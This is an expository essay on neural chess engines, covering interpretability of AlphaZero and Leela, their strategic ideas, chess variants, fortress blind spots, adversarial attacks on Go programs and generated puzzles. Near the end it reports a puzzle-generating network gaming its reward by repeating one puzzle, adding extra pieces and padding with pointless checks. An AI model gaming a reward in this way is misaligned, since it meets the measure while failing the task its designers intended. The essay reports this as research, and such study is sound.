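The ratings come from games between engines, with a margin of error of about 40 points, and are not comparable with human ratings. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that the DeepMind network that had a rating of 2,299 among engines reached 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess. Nobody has tested any of these networks in slow games, so Miłosz and colleagues call them "master strength" rather than "grandmaster".

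In the most recent work, from August 2026, the same researchers took Leela's transformer, which had learned by imitating a search, and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo points and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. The gain is small, and luck probably inflated it because this was the best of many versions.

Their tests of forced mates show how far ahead the original network can calculate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two and 92.6% of mates in three, but only 77% of mates in four and 58% of mates in five. *Tracing the Thought* describes a position where the same network preferred a pawn capture, with a probability of 35.8%, to a queen move that mates at once, with 28.8%. The analysis attributes this to the network overweighting defensive considerations around the pawn on g2, which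 pushed it towards a more cautious move.

This kind of calculation accounts for only part of the network's strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy only on puzzles, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it became about 260 points weaker in games. Most positions in a game have no winning combination, and in those the network must judge which side is better and which quiet move helps.

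*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives examples of such judgement. One Leela network found the only drawing move in a fortress and correctly rated the position as a draw. In another position, it shut the opponent's rook out of play. The network's developers chose these examples themselves, so they show what the network can do but not how reliably it does it.

Judgement and calculation are also hard to separate in principle. The network learned its probabilities from searches of hundreds of positions per move, so a choice that looks like intuition may be the stored result of a lot of calculation. A person might learn to judge that a king is unsafe, but would find it much harder to learn a habit that depends on following several lines seven half-moves deep.

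### What the remaining activations might hold

AlphaZero had seen no human games, yet it arrived at the usual piece values and learned about material before king safety. These concepts are not new, but their rediscovery suggests that human chess theory is not arbitrary. They are evidently useful to any strong player, human or machine.

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined, so McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds recurring patterns in the activations without a list of concepts. In each layer, it replaces the 256 numbers for each square with 36, chosen so that combinations of them reproduce the originals as closely as possible. This gave 720 patterns across all 20 layers.

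Some of the patterns were easy to interpret. One in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could reach each square. But the researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, where their probes had also stopped improving.

Finer methods have since explained more. *Tracing the Thought* breaks up the activations of Leela's BT4 network into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to one recognisable thing. Two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's individual units averaged 2.05. The researchers then checked some features against written rules, such as "a square where the player's queen or rook can give check". This check is also biased towards concepts people already know,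 because somebody has to write the rule.

Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in patterns that "actually make little sense for humans". Because AlphaZero is so strong, he suspected that the patterns are sound and that people may be missing something important. He may be right, but an unexplained pattern may also be a mix of familiar concepts, or help the network turn its assessment into a move. Or it may be useful only for the engine's own search, as with the queen that AlphaZero's network had to detect and Stockfish's formula could ignore. To show that a pattern is a new concept, researchers would have to isolate it, confirm that human play lacks it and find out whether strong players can learn it. A later DeepMind team attempted this with grandmasters.

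## Strategic ideas in AlphaZero's games and their human precedents

*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) gives the fullest account of how AlphaZero plays. DeepMind gave Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan unpublished games from AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish, along with some of AlphaZero's evaluations. They group AlphaZero's play into themes such as piece activity, advancing the rook's pawn, sacrifices and defence, and compare some of its games with older human games.

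A single older game is enough to prove that an idea existed before AlphaZero. The older games cannot show how often people used the idea, and Sadler and Regan chose both the AlphaZero examples and the older ones. In the moves below, x marks a capture and + a check.

### The march of the h-pawn

Players usually protect the king by castling, which moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the king's other side. Black's king then typically stands on g8, behind pawns on the f-, g- and h-files. A white pawn on h6 attacks g7, so the king cannot go there. White's queen can threaten mate on g7 with the pawn's support, so Black has to keep pieces nearby to prevent it. The pawn is also two steps from promotion, which matters if the game reaches an ending.

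White gives up very little by advancing the pawn, since it ties down several pieces. But the benefit may take 20 or 30 moves to appear, which is further than an engine can calculate in most positions. The chess author Joshua Doknjas reports that neural-network engines rate the advance much higher than older engines did.

The 2017 match game that Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks" shows the effect of a pawn on h6. After 45 moves AlphaZero, playing White, had a pawn there but was two pawns down. Stockfish had just put its queen on h8, beside its king on g8. The game continued 46.Qb4 Nc5 47.Rxc5 bxc5 48.Qh4 Rde8 49.Rf6 Rf8 50.Qf4.

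AlphaZero had given up a rook for a knight and was now four points behind on Shannon's scale. But Stockfish's king had no legal move, and its queen could go only to g7, where the h-pawn would take it, or to f6, where it would be lost for a rook. Stockfish waited for six moves, gave up the queen for the rook, and lost on move 60. Sadler's own engines also chose the queen's retreat to h8 after six hours or more of analysis, so it was not a careless mistake.

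Sadler (2021), in *The Silicon Road to Chess Improvement*, illustrates the value of an advanced h-pawn in an ending with a 2020 game between Stockfish, using its NNUE network, and Leela. On move 150 Stockfish, which had a pawn on h6, moved its queen to h5, where a pawn could take it. The capture opened the g-file for Stockfish's rooks, which broke through and took the pawn on h7. Seven moves after the sacrifice, Stockfish's h-pawn became a queen.

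Fischer and Kasparov both attacked castled kings with the h-pawn long before AlphaZero. In a famous win against Bent Larsen in 1958, Fischer pushed the pawn to h5, exchanged it on g6 to open the file, and then gave up a rook for a knight on h5. Fischer was attacking directly along the file, whereas AlphaZero often leaves the pawn on h6 and pursues another plan.

The closest parallel in *Game Changer* is a 2007 game between the teenage Magnus Carlsen and Vasily Ivanchuk. In a Grünfeld Defence, an opening in which Black's bishop goes to g7 in front of the king, Carlsen played 15.h4 and 16.h5, then used the pawn to threaten the dark squares around the king. Ivanchuk could not take the pawn on h4 because White would have trapped his queen. Carlsen played this ten years before AlphaZero existed, so the advance was an existing idea that AlphaZero revalued.

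### Material for activity

In most chess sacrifices, a player gives up a piece after calculating a way to win it back or give mate within a few moves. In a long-term sacrifice, the player gives up a piece without expecting a quick return, because the remaining pieces will be more active than the opponent's, meaning that they can reach more useful squares. A rook that cannot leave its corner still counts as five points of material, but it contributes little to the game.

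Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan why such sacrifices suit the engine. Conventional engines also counted piece activity, but they applied the same bonus in nearly every position, so it had to be small to avoid doing harm where activity did not matter. A neural network does not have this limit because it can vary the weight from position to position. AlphaZero's network also estimates the result of the game rather than the balance of material, so it has no particular reason to hold on to a pawn.

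A game from the 2018 match, "Exactly how to attack", illustrates these estimates. AlphaZero, as White, obtained two bishops against a bishop and a knight, then sacrificed its g- and h-pawns. Before its 30th move it was two pawns down. Its bishop on b2 pointed at Black's knight on f6 and the rook behind it on g7, but White's own pawn on d4 blocked the diagonal.

After only 64 simulations, AlphaZero gave White an expected score of 65.7%. The most interesting of its candidate moves were these:

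| Move | Network's first probability | Share of the search so far | Expected score after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.Bd3 | 29.8% | 19.4% | 60.1% |
| 30.Bf3 | 18.8% | 13.4% | 64.5% |
| 30.c6 | 16.2% | 10.4% | 77.3% |
| 30.d5 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 87.1% |

The network's first choice was a bishop retreat. AlphaZero instead played 30.d5, which opens the bishop's diagonal by pushing the d-pawn to a square where Black can capture it. The network ranked this move fourth, but the search found that it led to the best positions. AlphaZero's sacrifices therefore depend on both the network's judgement, which here rated White as better despite the missing pawns, and the search's calculation, which found how to use the advantage.

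In a stranger-looking example from 2017, AlphaZero had sacrificed a minor piece and a pawn to expose Black's king on g6. Black's g-pawn was attacking AlphaZero's queen on h4, so AlphaZero retreated it to the corner with 26.Qh1, behind its own bishop on g2. Sadler gives the main point as 26...Nd7 27.g4 Bxg4 28.Be4+ Bf5 29.Bxf5+ Rxf5 30.Rxd7. White has won back the piece, and the queen controls the long diagonal from h1. After 30...Re8 31.Bd4 White threatens two decisive checks.

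Few people would consider 26.Qh1, but sacrificing for lasting activity is an old idea. The grandmaster Tigran Petrosian, later world champion, made a celebrated sacrifice of this kind against Samuel Reshevsky in 1953, offering a rook for a bishop to get a blockading square for his knight. The Chess.com article *AlphaZero: Its Great Predecessors*, by the grandmaster Gserper, likewise compares AlphaZero's sacrifices to those of human world champions. Sadler felt as if he had found the lost notebooks of a great attacking player such as Alexander Alekhine. AlphaZero's sacrifices are an old idea given a new value, and the change is clearest in comparison with older engines.

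### Shutting in the king: a game in detail

A king in the middle of the board is a liability while the queens are on, but a useful piece in the endgame. A player who shuts in the opponent's king effectively has an extra piece on the rest of the board. In the 2018 game that Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class", AlphaZero did this to Stockfish without ever being ahead in material.

Stockfish played White against AlphaZero. After White's 31st move, each side had two rooks and six pawns. White also had a bishop and knight, and Black had two bishops. White's king stood on h2, behind pawns on g2 and h3. Black had a pawn on h4 and another far down the board on a3. Sadler thought the a3-pawn was one of Black's best assets and expected AlphaZero to exchange a bishop for White's knight, but AlphaZero gave the pawn away instead.

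The last column counts material on Shannon's scale, once any exchange is complete:

| Moves | What happens | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 31...c5 32.Nc2 g5 33.Nxa3 | Black drives the knight back and lets it take the a-pawn, far from the kingside | White +1 |
| 33...g4 34.Kg1 g3 | Black's pawns on g3 and h4 take the squares f2 and h2 from White's king | White +1 |
| 35.Be3 Ra8 36.Nc4 Rh6 37.Rb2 Ra6 38.Bc1 b5 39.Ne3 Ra4 40.c4 bxc4 | Black's rook enters along the a-file, which the sacrifice opened | Equal |
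| 41.Nd5 c3 42.Nxc3 Rc4 43.Bd2 Rc6 | Black gives up another pawn and brings the second rook across from h6 | White +1 |
| 44.Kf1 Be6 45.Rb1 Rb4 46.Ree1 Bc4+ | White's king tries to leave, and the bishop closes the way out | White +1 |
| 47.Kg1 Rc8 48.Rbc1 Bd3 49.Nd5 Rb2 50.Bc3 Rxa2 | Black wins back the pawn | Equal |
| 51.Ra1 Rxa1 52.Bxa1 c4 53.Nf6+ Kd8 | Black exchanges White's active rook, and White's knight goes to f6 | Equal |
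| 54.Bc3 Rb8 55.Bd4 Bb4 56.Rd1 Rb5 57.Kh1 Bc5 | Black offers to exchange the bishop that is holding up the c-pawn | Equal; Black wins |

In the final position each side has a rook, two minor pieces (bishops or knights) and four pawns. But White's king can only move between g1 and h1, and White's knight on f6 is too far away to stop Black's c-pawn. If White exchanges bishops, the game goes 58.Bxc5 Rxc5 59.Kg1 Ke7 60.Kh1 c3 and White can't stop the pawn.

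AlphaZero was therefore never ahead on material in these 27 moves, although it won. Material is only one part of Stockfish 8's evaluation, but in endings it tends to be the largest. Sadler and Regan print a breakdown of one sample position from Stockfish's online evaluation guide. The endgame score favours Black by 283 points. Material alone favours Black by 306, while the terms for mobility and the king favour White by only 17 and 18. A formula like this lowers White's score for a passive king or a misplaced knight, but it would take many such penalties to outweigh a pawn. Stockfish's search can correct the formula, but only when the damage comes soon enough for the search to reach it.

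White could also have gone wrong by choosing weak moves after the sacrifice. Sadler used engines to look for improvements and tried the natural 40.Nd5, but it did not give White clear equality because the king was still shut in.

People had also won games by immobilising a king. Sadler and Regan give the example of Judit Polgar, then one of the world's best players, beating Laurent Fressinet in 2000. Her 27.Qf6 tied down both Black's king on g8 and the rook on h8, and she then brought her own rook into the attack. Sadler compares 27.Qf6 to AlphaZero's 49.Rf6 in "Risky rooks". Polgar's move was part of a quick attack, while AlphaZero kept Stockfish's king shut in from move 34 of an endgame until the end. This is again a known idea that AlphaZero revalued, and the evidence is one striking game and a handful of others that Sadler and Regan selected.

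### Play on both wings

A cramped defender cannot move pieces quickly from one side of the board to the other. An attacker with more room can therefore make a threat on one wing, wait for the defenders to gather there, and switch to the other. In "Endgame class", Black's rook went from h5 to h6 and then, with 43...Rc6, across to the queenside, where White's pieces had to meet it without help from their king.

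Carlsen's game against Ivanchuk has the same pattern. Carlsen moved his queen to g5 to threaten the king, and Ivanchuk replied 22...h6. Carlsen then played 23.Qc1, pinning a knight to Black's queen on the c-file, where Black had hoped for counterplay. Three moves later, Carlsen was winning the knight.

Gserper found precedents for AlphaZero's play in one of the ten games that DeepMind released in 2017. AlphaZero pushed a pawn to b4 and later b5, which left Black's queenside pieces with few moves. According to Gserper, this idea was more than a century old. AlphaZero then deliberately gave up castling rights, because the centre was stable and Black could not threaten the king, and attacked on the kingside. Alekhine had used the same plan, also with a bind on the centre and queenside, to beat the former world champion José Raúl Capablanca in their last tournament game.

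Later engines also use the whole board to defend. In a training game that Sadler ran between two versions of Stockfish, Black had weak pawns on the queenside. It pushed its h-pawn to h4 to stop White gaining space on the kingside, and later put a knight on f4. Play on both wings is the least novel of the four ideas. Strong players had long taught it as a principle, and judging by the human parallels, AlphaZero changed little beyond players' view of how well it can be done.

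### How alien was AlphaZero's style?

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in December 2017 that AlphaZero played in an "almost alien" way, like neither a person nor a program. Peter Heine Nielsen, Carlsen's coach, compared its games to a superior species landing on Earth and showing people how it plays chess. But a year later Kasparov wrote in *Science* that he was pleased to see a dynamic style much like his own, and that because AlphaZero programs itself, its style reflects the truth about chess.

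Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, published by ChessBase, disagrees with the first two. He credits neural-network engines with making the h-pawn advance popular, but writes that the idea is "not at all new". Sadler and Regan also say that much of AlphaZero's play matches the wisdom people had gathered over 200 years, and they think this is why people can learn from it.

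These statements compare AlphaZero with different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. AlphaZero looked alien next to the engines of 2017, which rarely gave up material without a calculated return, but next to Alekhine, Petrosian or Kasparov it looks like a very strong attacking player who makes few mistakes. Moves such as 26.Qh1 surprised grandmasters, but players already had names for the plans behind them. None of the four ideas meets the standard for a new concept.

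There are two reasons not to treat this as the final answer. First, a book organised by themes can only include ideas that its authors recognise. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, told Sadler and Regan that the network may learn complex features that help it but are hard for people to interpret. Chapters on outposts and rook's pawns would miss these. Second, Lai said that AlphaZero rediscovered well-known human opening lines during training and then often dropped them because it found refutations. A refutation is new knowledge about a particular line, even if it uses only familiar principles. But AlphaZero's preferences can also change from one training run to the next, as the split over the Berlin defence showed, so it may drop an opening without having refuted it.

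### Nine games without a history

New ideas are hard to find in ordinary chess because people have played it for centuries. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Vladimir Kramnik avoided this problem by changing the rules. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine chess variants, for a million steps each, with the same settings as for the normal game. People had proposed most of these variants before, but none had a body of expert play.

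Each trained engine then played itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. The researchers varied the first ten moves of each side to avoid repeating games. They also estimated the value of each piece, with the same kind of formula that McGrath and colleagues later used:

| Rules | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | Knight, bishop, rook, queen (pawn = 1) |
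|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 88% | 97.9% | 3.05, 3.33, 5.63, 9.5 |
| No castling | 84% | 96.8% | 2.97, 3.13, 5.02, 9.49 |
| No castling in the first 10 moves | 90% | 98.5% | 3.14, 3.40, 5.37, 9.85 |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | 89% | 98.8% | 2.95, 3.14, 5.36, 9.62 |
| Stalemate (no legal move, but not in check) wins | 86% | 97.1% | 2.95, 3.13, 4.76, 8.96 |
| "Torpedo": pawns may always move two squares | 72% | 89.4% | 2.25, 2.46, 3.58, 7.12 |
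| "Semi-torpedo": two squares from the second or third rank | 81% | 96.4% | 2.72, 2.95, 4.69, 8.3 |
| Pawns may also step back | 92% | 99.0% | 2.65, 2.85, 4.67, 9.39 |
| Pawns may also step sideways | 88% | 98.0% | 1.8, 1.98, 2.99, 5.92 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 88% | 98.1% | 3.10, 3.22, 5.34, 9.42 |

The values for ordinary chess come out close to the traditional ones, which gives some confidence in the values for the variants. Rules that make pawns more mobile lower the value of every other piece, because values are measured in pawns and the pawn has become stronger. When pawns can step sideways, a knight is worth less than two of them, and AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is usually a bad trade in ordinary chess.

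More time meant more draws under every set of rules, so all these games may be draws with perfect play. Four versions consistently had fewer draws than ordinary chess: torpedo, semi-torpedo, no castling and stalemate as a win. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the later journal version of the study, gives a probability of at least 99.9% that each of the four has fewer draws at one second per move, but this lower bound falls to 87% at one minute per move.

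Removing castling also changed the openings. In ordinary chess, this version of AlphaZero strongly preferred to meet 1.e4 with the Berlin defence, where White's main reply is to castle. Without castling, that line disappears and AlphaZero has more options. The researchers used the network's move probabilities to estimate how many continuations it treats as plausible over the 20 half-moves after 1.e4. The estimate rises from about 20 billion in ordinary chess to 810 billion without castling.

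The Chigorin Defence (1.d4 d5 2.c4 Nc6) became nearly unplayable for Black when pawns could move sideways. White won 720 of 1,000 fast games, compared with 197 under normal rules. Tomašev and colleagues found that White had a long-term advantage, which AlphaZero kept converting into wins, but no short tactical refutation.

Kramnik studied the games and found that some patterns in the variant where pawns can move sideways looked "alien" to someone used to ordinary chess. Players normally attack pawns that can no longer defend each other, but a pawn that can move sideways is never permanently weak, so this basic principle of strategy no longer holds. This comes closer to a new concept than anything in the games against Stockfish, but it follows from the rule change and does not carry over to ordinary chess.

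Kramnik thought that without castling the main principles of development and king safety still hold, but players need new ways to apply them. They have to walk the king to safety over several moves and decide when to do so. AlphaZero often pushed a rook's pawn early, and Kramnik explained that the purpose is to give the rook a way out along the edge of the board rather than to cramp the enemy king.

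### What happened when people stopped castling

Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first no-castling match between grandmasters in London in December 2019. A tournament in Chennai followed in January 2020, and 89% of its games were decisive, whereas only 16% of AlphaZero's no-castling games were, even at one second per move. The Chennai players were playing blitz, with a few minutes for all their moves, in positions none of them had studied, so the high share of wins reflects mistakes as well as the new rule. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with ordinary blitz games between the same players. Kramnik expected the number of decisive games to be highest before people had worked out new opening theory.

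The analysis of two blitz games shows players going wrong by following old habits. In one, Arjun Kalyan, playing White against the future world champion D. Gukesh, made the usual move of putting a knight on f3 on move four. AlphaZero preferred to keep that square free for a pawn that could shelter the king later. Both players then waited too long to move their kings, and Kalyan took the chance to sacrifice a bishop on f5 and won.

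In the other game, Boris Gelfand opened with 1.f4 and Kramnik answered 1...h5. Beginners are usually advised not to push a rook's pawn on the first move, but AlphaZero's games had shown it to be a strong idea under these rules. Kramnik had spent months with those games, so he probably took the idea from them. He won, although AlphaZero's analysis found that he had pushed the pawn on to h4 too early and later missed a much stronger bishop move.

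## Positions that self-play misses, and training for variety

AlphaZero trains only on games it plays against itself, so it learns most about the positions its own style of play leads to. As the network improves, it gives most of the probability to a few moves, and its games concentrate on the lines that follow from them. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diversifying AI* that chess is too large for any engine to find perfect play. Training therefore ends at one of many good ways of playing, and which one depends on the network's size, the depth of its search and the games it happened to play.

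Even a perfect player would miss some positions in self-play. If two moves are equally good and the engine always plays the first, the positions after the second never come up, because the same network plays both sides. Positions that arise only after a mistake also become rare, because a strong engine avoids the mistake. This matters little in a game from the starting position, but people also use engines to analyse their own games, which are full of mistakes, and to check composed problems that no ordinary game would reach. The random noise in AlphaZero's self-play widens the range only somewhat, since many unusual positions take a long series of unlikely moves to reach.

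### Fortresses and Penrose positions

In a fortress, the weaker side can draw no matter how much extra material the opponent has, and a person can often see this from the locked pawns. An engine may keep reporting a winning score because the opponent still has the extra material as far ahead as the engine can search.

The physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human creativity is not entirely algorithmic, composed positions of this kind that computers misjudge. In one of them, White is to move:

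| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | a1 | a8 |
| Pawns | a5, c5, d6, g3, h2 | a6, c6, d7, g4, h3 |
| Other pieces | none | knight on b8, bishops on b7, c8 and e6 |

Black is 12 points ahead on Shannon's scale. But every pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn, and Black's king, knight and two of its bishops cannot get out from behind their own pawns. The bishop on e6 can move, but only on light squares, so it cannot attack White's pawns, which all stand on dark squares. White draws by moving the king between a1 and b2, which are also dark.

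Zahavy and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network alone rated this position as a win for White, and that a search corrected the estimate to a draw. In Penrose's best-known position, White draws by moving the king to a light square and loses with any other move. There the network predicted a win and gave every legal move about the same probability, while the search predicted a loss.

An engine can misjudge a position and still play it well. According to a chess column in Business Standard, engines score Penrose's position as lost for White but defend it without a mistake. The error matters more when an engine plays the stronger side, because it may steer into a fortress that it scores as winning.

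To find out why such positions are hard, Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 of them, the "Penrose set", and asked the engine for the correct result of each. A smaller "Challenge set" had 15 puzzles, most of which require several correct moves in a row. The researchers then retrained AlphaZero so that half of its self-play games began from positions in these sets. The engine never saw the solutions. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above:

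| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 12% | 4% |
| Half the games start from the test positions | 76% | 96% |
| Some start from later positions in the same puzzles | 88% | 96% |
| More random choice of moves during training | 94% | 96% |
| Varied counts towards the 50-move draw rule | 94% | 100% |

The improvement on the Penrose set may be exaggerated, because ordinary AlphaZero solved about 41% of it in another experiment with the same amount of search. Still, the engine clearly learned to solve the positions once it could practise them. This counts against the idea that people solve them by some non-algorithmic ability, since trial and error is an ordinary computation.

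However, what the engine learned applied mostly to positions like those it had trained on. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 of the Penrose set's positions and tested it on the other 17, picked at random, it solved 15. Many of these were small variations of positions it had practised. When they instead held back Penrose's best-known position and all its variations, it solved only 2 of 17. A person who understands that neither side can get through a locked pawn chain can apply the idea to a new one, but AlphaZero mostly could not.

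### What engines still get wrong

Other self-taught engines have the same weakness. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in which the best Leela network failed some fortress positions even after a million simulations. Often it had barely searched the right move. Steingrimsson got better results by making the engine search several of its top moves, and suggested training a varied group of engines.

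Conventional engines also misjudge fortresses. The fortress that one Leela network correctly rated as a draw came from a game against Stockfish, in which an earlier network had built it from a lost position. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Stockfish scored the position at +7, more than the value of a rook, after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves.

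In tests by Zahavy and colleagues, Stockfish 15 solved 57% of the Penrose set with 20 minutes per move. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, solved 58%. Stockfish has since reached version 19, and its developers say the search changes in version 18 made it much better at handling fortresses. Current engines therefore probably solve more of the set, but their design doesn't guarantee that they will recognise a fortress of an unfamiliar shape.

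### Opponents that exploit the gaps

Researchers have studied deliberate attacks on self-taught engines mostly in Go, where players surround groups of stones to capture them. They usually target KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and added one stone of each colour where neither affected the result. In 58% of the games, they found a position where this made KataGo play a losing move, even with 50 simulations of search. Amateur players confirmed that 90% of the examples they checked were obvious errors. In one, KataGo stopped attacking a large white group and saved four of its own stones instead. Its network had given the right move such a low probability that 50 simulations were too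 few to show that the move was good. The attack was harder when KataGo used more simulations.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first successful opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Lan and colleagues objected that this opponent would lose under normal scoring. But Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another opponent, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

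This opponent beat KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, and in 72% when it used ten million. Yet amateurs beat the opponent easily. Human experts learned its method and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Each held up well against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them:

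| Defence | Newly trained attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Starting some self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups | 65% at 4,096 simulations per move; a later attacker won 56% at 65,536 against a later network |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and KataGo in turn | 42% at 65,536 simulations for the last attacker; 81% at 512 but only 4% at 4,096 for a separate one |
| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer | 78% at 65,536 simulations |

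The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 simulations per move. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and people could see little difference between them. As in the Penrose experiment, the program had learned to handle particular shapes without learning what they had in common.

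Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the problem. An engine that always meets an opponent with its own strengths and habits gets no practice against plans that neither side would try.

None of these attacks was on a chess engine. Chess may leave less room for them because engine strength in chess is largely transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A nearly always beats C. Zahavy and colleagues suggest this may be why none of the six ways they tried of matching chess players with opponents clearly beat the others. People have exploited chess engines, though such wins have become rare. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top conventional engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until it overreached.

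### Rewarding players for being different

Zahavy and colleagues responded to these blind spots by training a group of ten AlphaZero players together. All ten share one network, which receives an extra input specifying which player it should be. Together they played as many self-play games as an ordinary AlphaZero. Player 0 was rewarded only for results. The other nine also received a bonus for reaching positions unlike those of the most similar player in the group:

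bonus = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) × φ · (ψ − ψ′)

- φ describes the current position, with a 1 or 0 for each type of piece on each square, plus castling rights.
- ψ is the average of φ over the player's own games, and ψ′ is the same average for the most similar other player.
- d is the distance between the two averages, and ℓ is the distance the researchers wanted.

Suppose a player has a knight on f5 in 10% of its positions and the most similar player has one there in 4%. Whenever the knight stands on f5, it adds 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 to the last part of the formula. If d is half of ℓ, the first part is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, so the knight adds about 0.05 to the bonus. When d reaches ℓ, the bonus disappears and the player can concentrate on winning. Beyond ℓ, the bonus turns negative and pulls the two players back together, which discourages them from playing badly just to be different.

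The group's ten players did play differently from one another. Player 5 liked to develop its king's bishop to g2, for example, and player 3 castled later than the others. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they searched 400 simulations, and 1.65 when they searched 100,000.

To solve a puzzle, all ten players search the position separately, and the program then has to pick one answer without knowing the solution. The rule that worked best in most tests lists the players whose estimates of the position are close to the highest, and takes the player with the lowest estimate on that list. This avoids relying on the most optimistic player, whose estimate is likely to be too high. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with 100 million simulations per search, along with Stockfish 15's results at 20 minutes per move:

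| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Group, one answer picked | Group, at least one player right | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Penrose set (53) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Challenge set (15) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |

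Picking one answer from the group beat ordinary AlphaZero on every set, by the widest margins on the hard ones. The extra searches alone do not explain this. In a smaller version of the experiment, groups of up to five different players solved more Lichess puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of searches. Separately trained copies of ordinary AlphaZero also solved more puzzles together than one copy did, which fits the earlier finding that training runs can disagree about the Berlin defence.

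However, Stockfish 15 scored higher than the group's picked answers on every set. The Lichess comparison is biased towards Stockfish, because Lichess used Stockfish to verify the solutions. Even so, the results suggest that many of AlphaZero's blind spots were not blind spots for engines in general.

Each player faced ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, which Matthew Sadler had chosen because they favoured one side, to reduce draws. The engines ran 400 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. Player 0 scored 54.3%, a lead of 30 Elo points. Picking the best player for each opening raised the score to 57.2%, a lead of 50 points.

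The 30 points came from training, since player 0 received no bonus for being different but learned from the group's more varied games. The other 20 points depend on knowing which player suits an opening. Zahavy and colleagues worked this out from hundreds of earlier games in the same opening against the same opponent, and an engine would not normally have those games. They also tested only very fast games.

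### Puzzles designed to mislead

Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make a program produce surprising positions rather than solve them. They trained networks on about 4 million Lichess puzzles, which come from people's online games, and then improved one network by trial and error. The network writes out a position, and Stockfish checks whether the position meets two conditions.

The first is that the position has only one good move. The program converts Stockfish's score for each move into a winning chance between −1 and 1, and the best move must be at least 0.5 ahead of the second best. A move that keeps a three-pawn advantage when every other move leads to equality barely passes.

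The second is that the move is counter-intuitive, which the researchers measure by how deep Stockfish has to search to find it:

score = 0.8 × depth/50 − 0.1 × value of captured piece/9

The score has to reach 0.1. A quiet move that Stockfish first finds at depth 8 scores 0.128 and passes. If the move captured a rook, it would score 0.072 and fail, because people look at captures first. Feng and colleagues tuned these weights on 84 examples they sorted by hand.

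A position that met both conditions earned a reward of 1, an illegal position −2, and anything else 0. With this reward alone, the network learned to keep producing the same puzzle. It also added extra queens and knights, or let the defender make pointless checks that delayed Stockfish in finding the solution. Feng and colleagues therefore rewarded a puzzle only if it also differed enough from earlier ones, and gave no reward for boards with more pieces of a kind than a game starts with. The share of positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% for Lichess puzzles.

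Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, from 0 to 3:

| Source | Creative | Counter-intuitive | Fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.05 | 2.22 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.49 |
| Generated, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| Generated, chosen by people for a booklet | 2.48 | 2.12 | 2.56 |

The booklet scored highest in all three, but its leads over the books in creativity and counter-intuitiveness were smaller than the spread of the ratings. People picked the booklet's puzzles from the best of about 4 million positions. The puzzles the program chose by itself scored below the books, so human taste accounts for part of the booklet's success.

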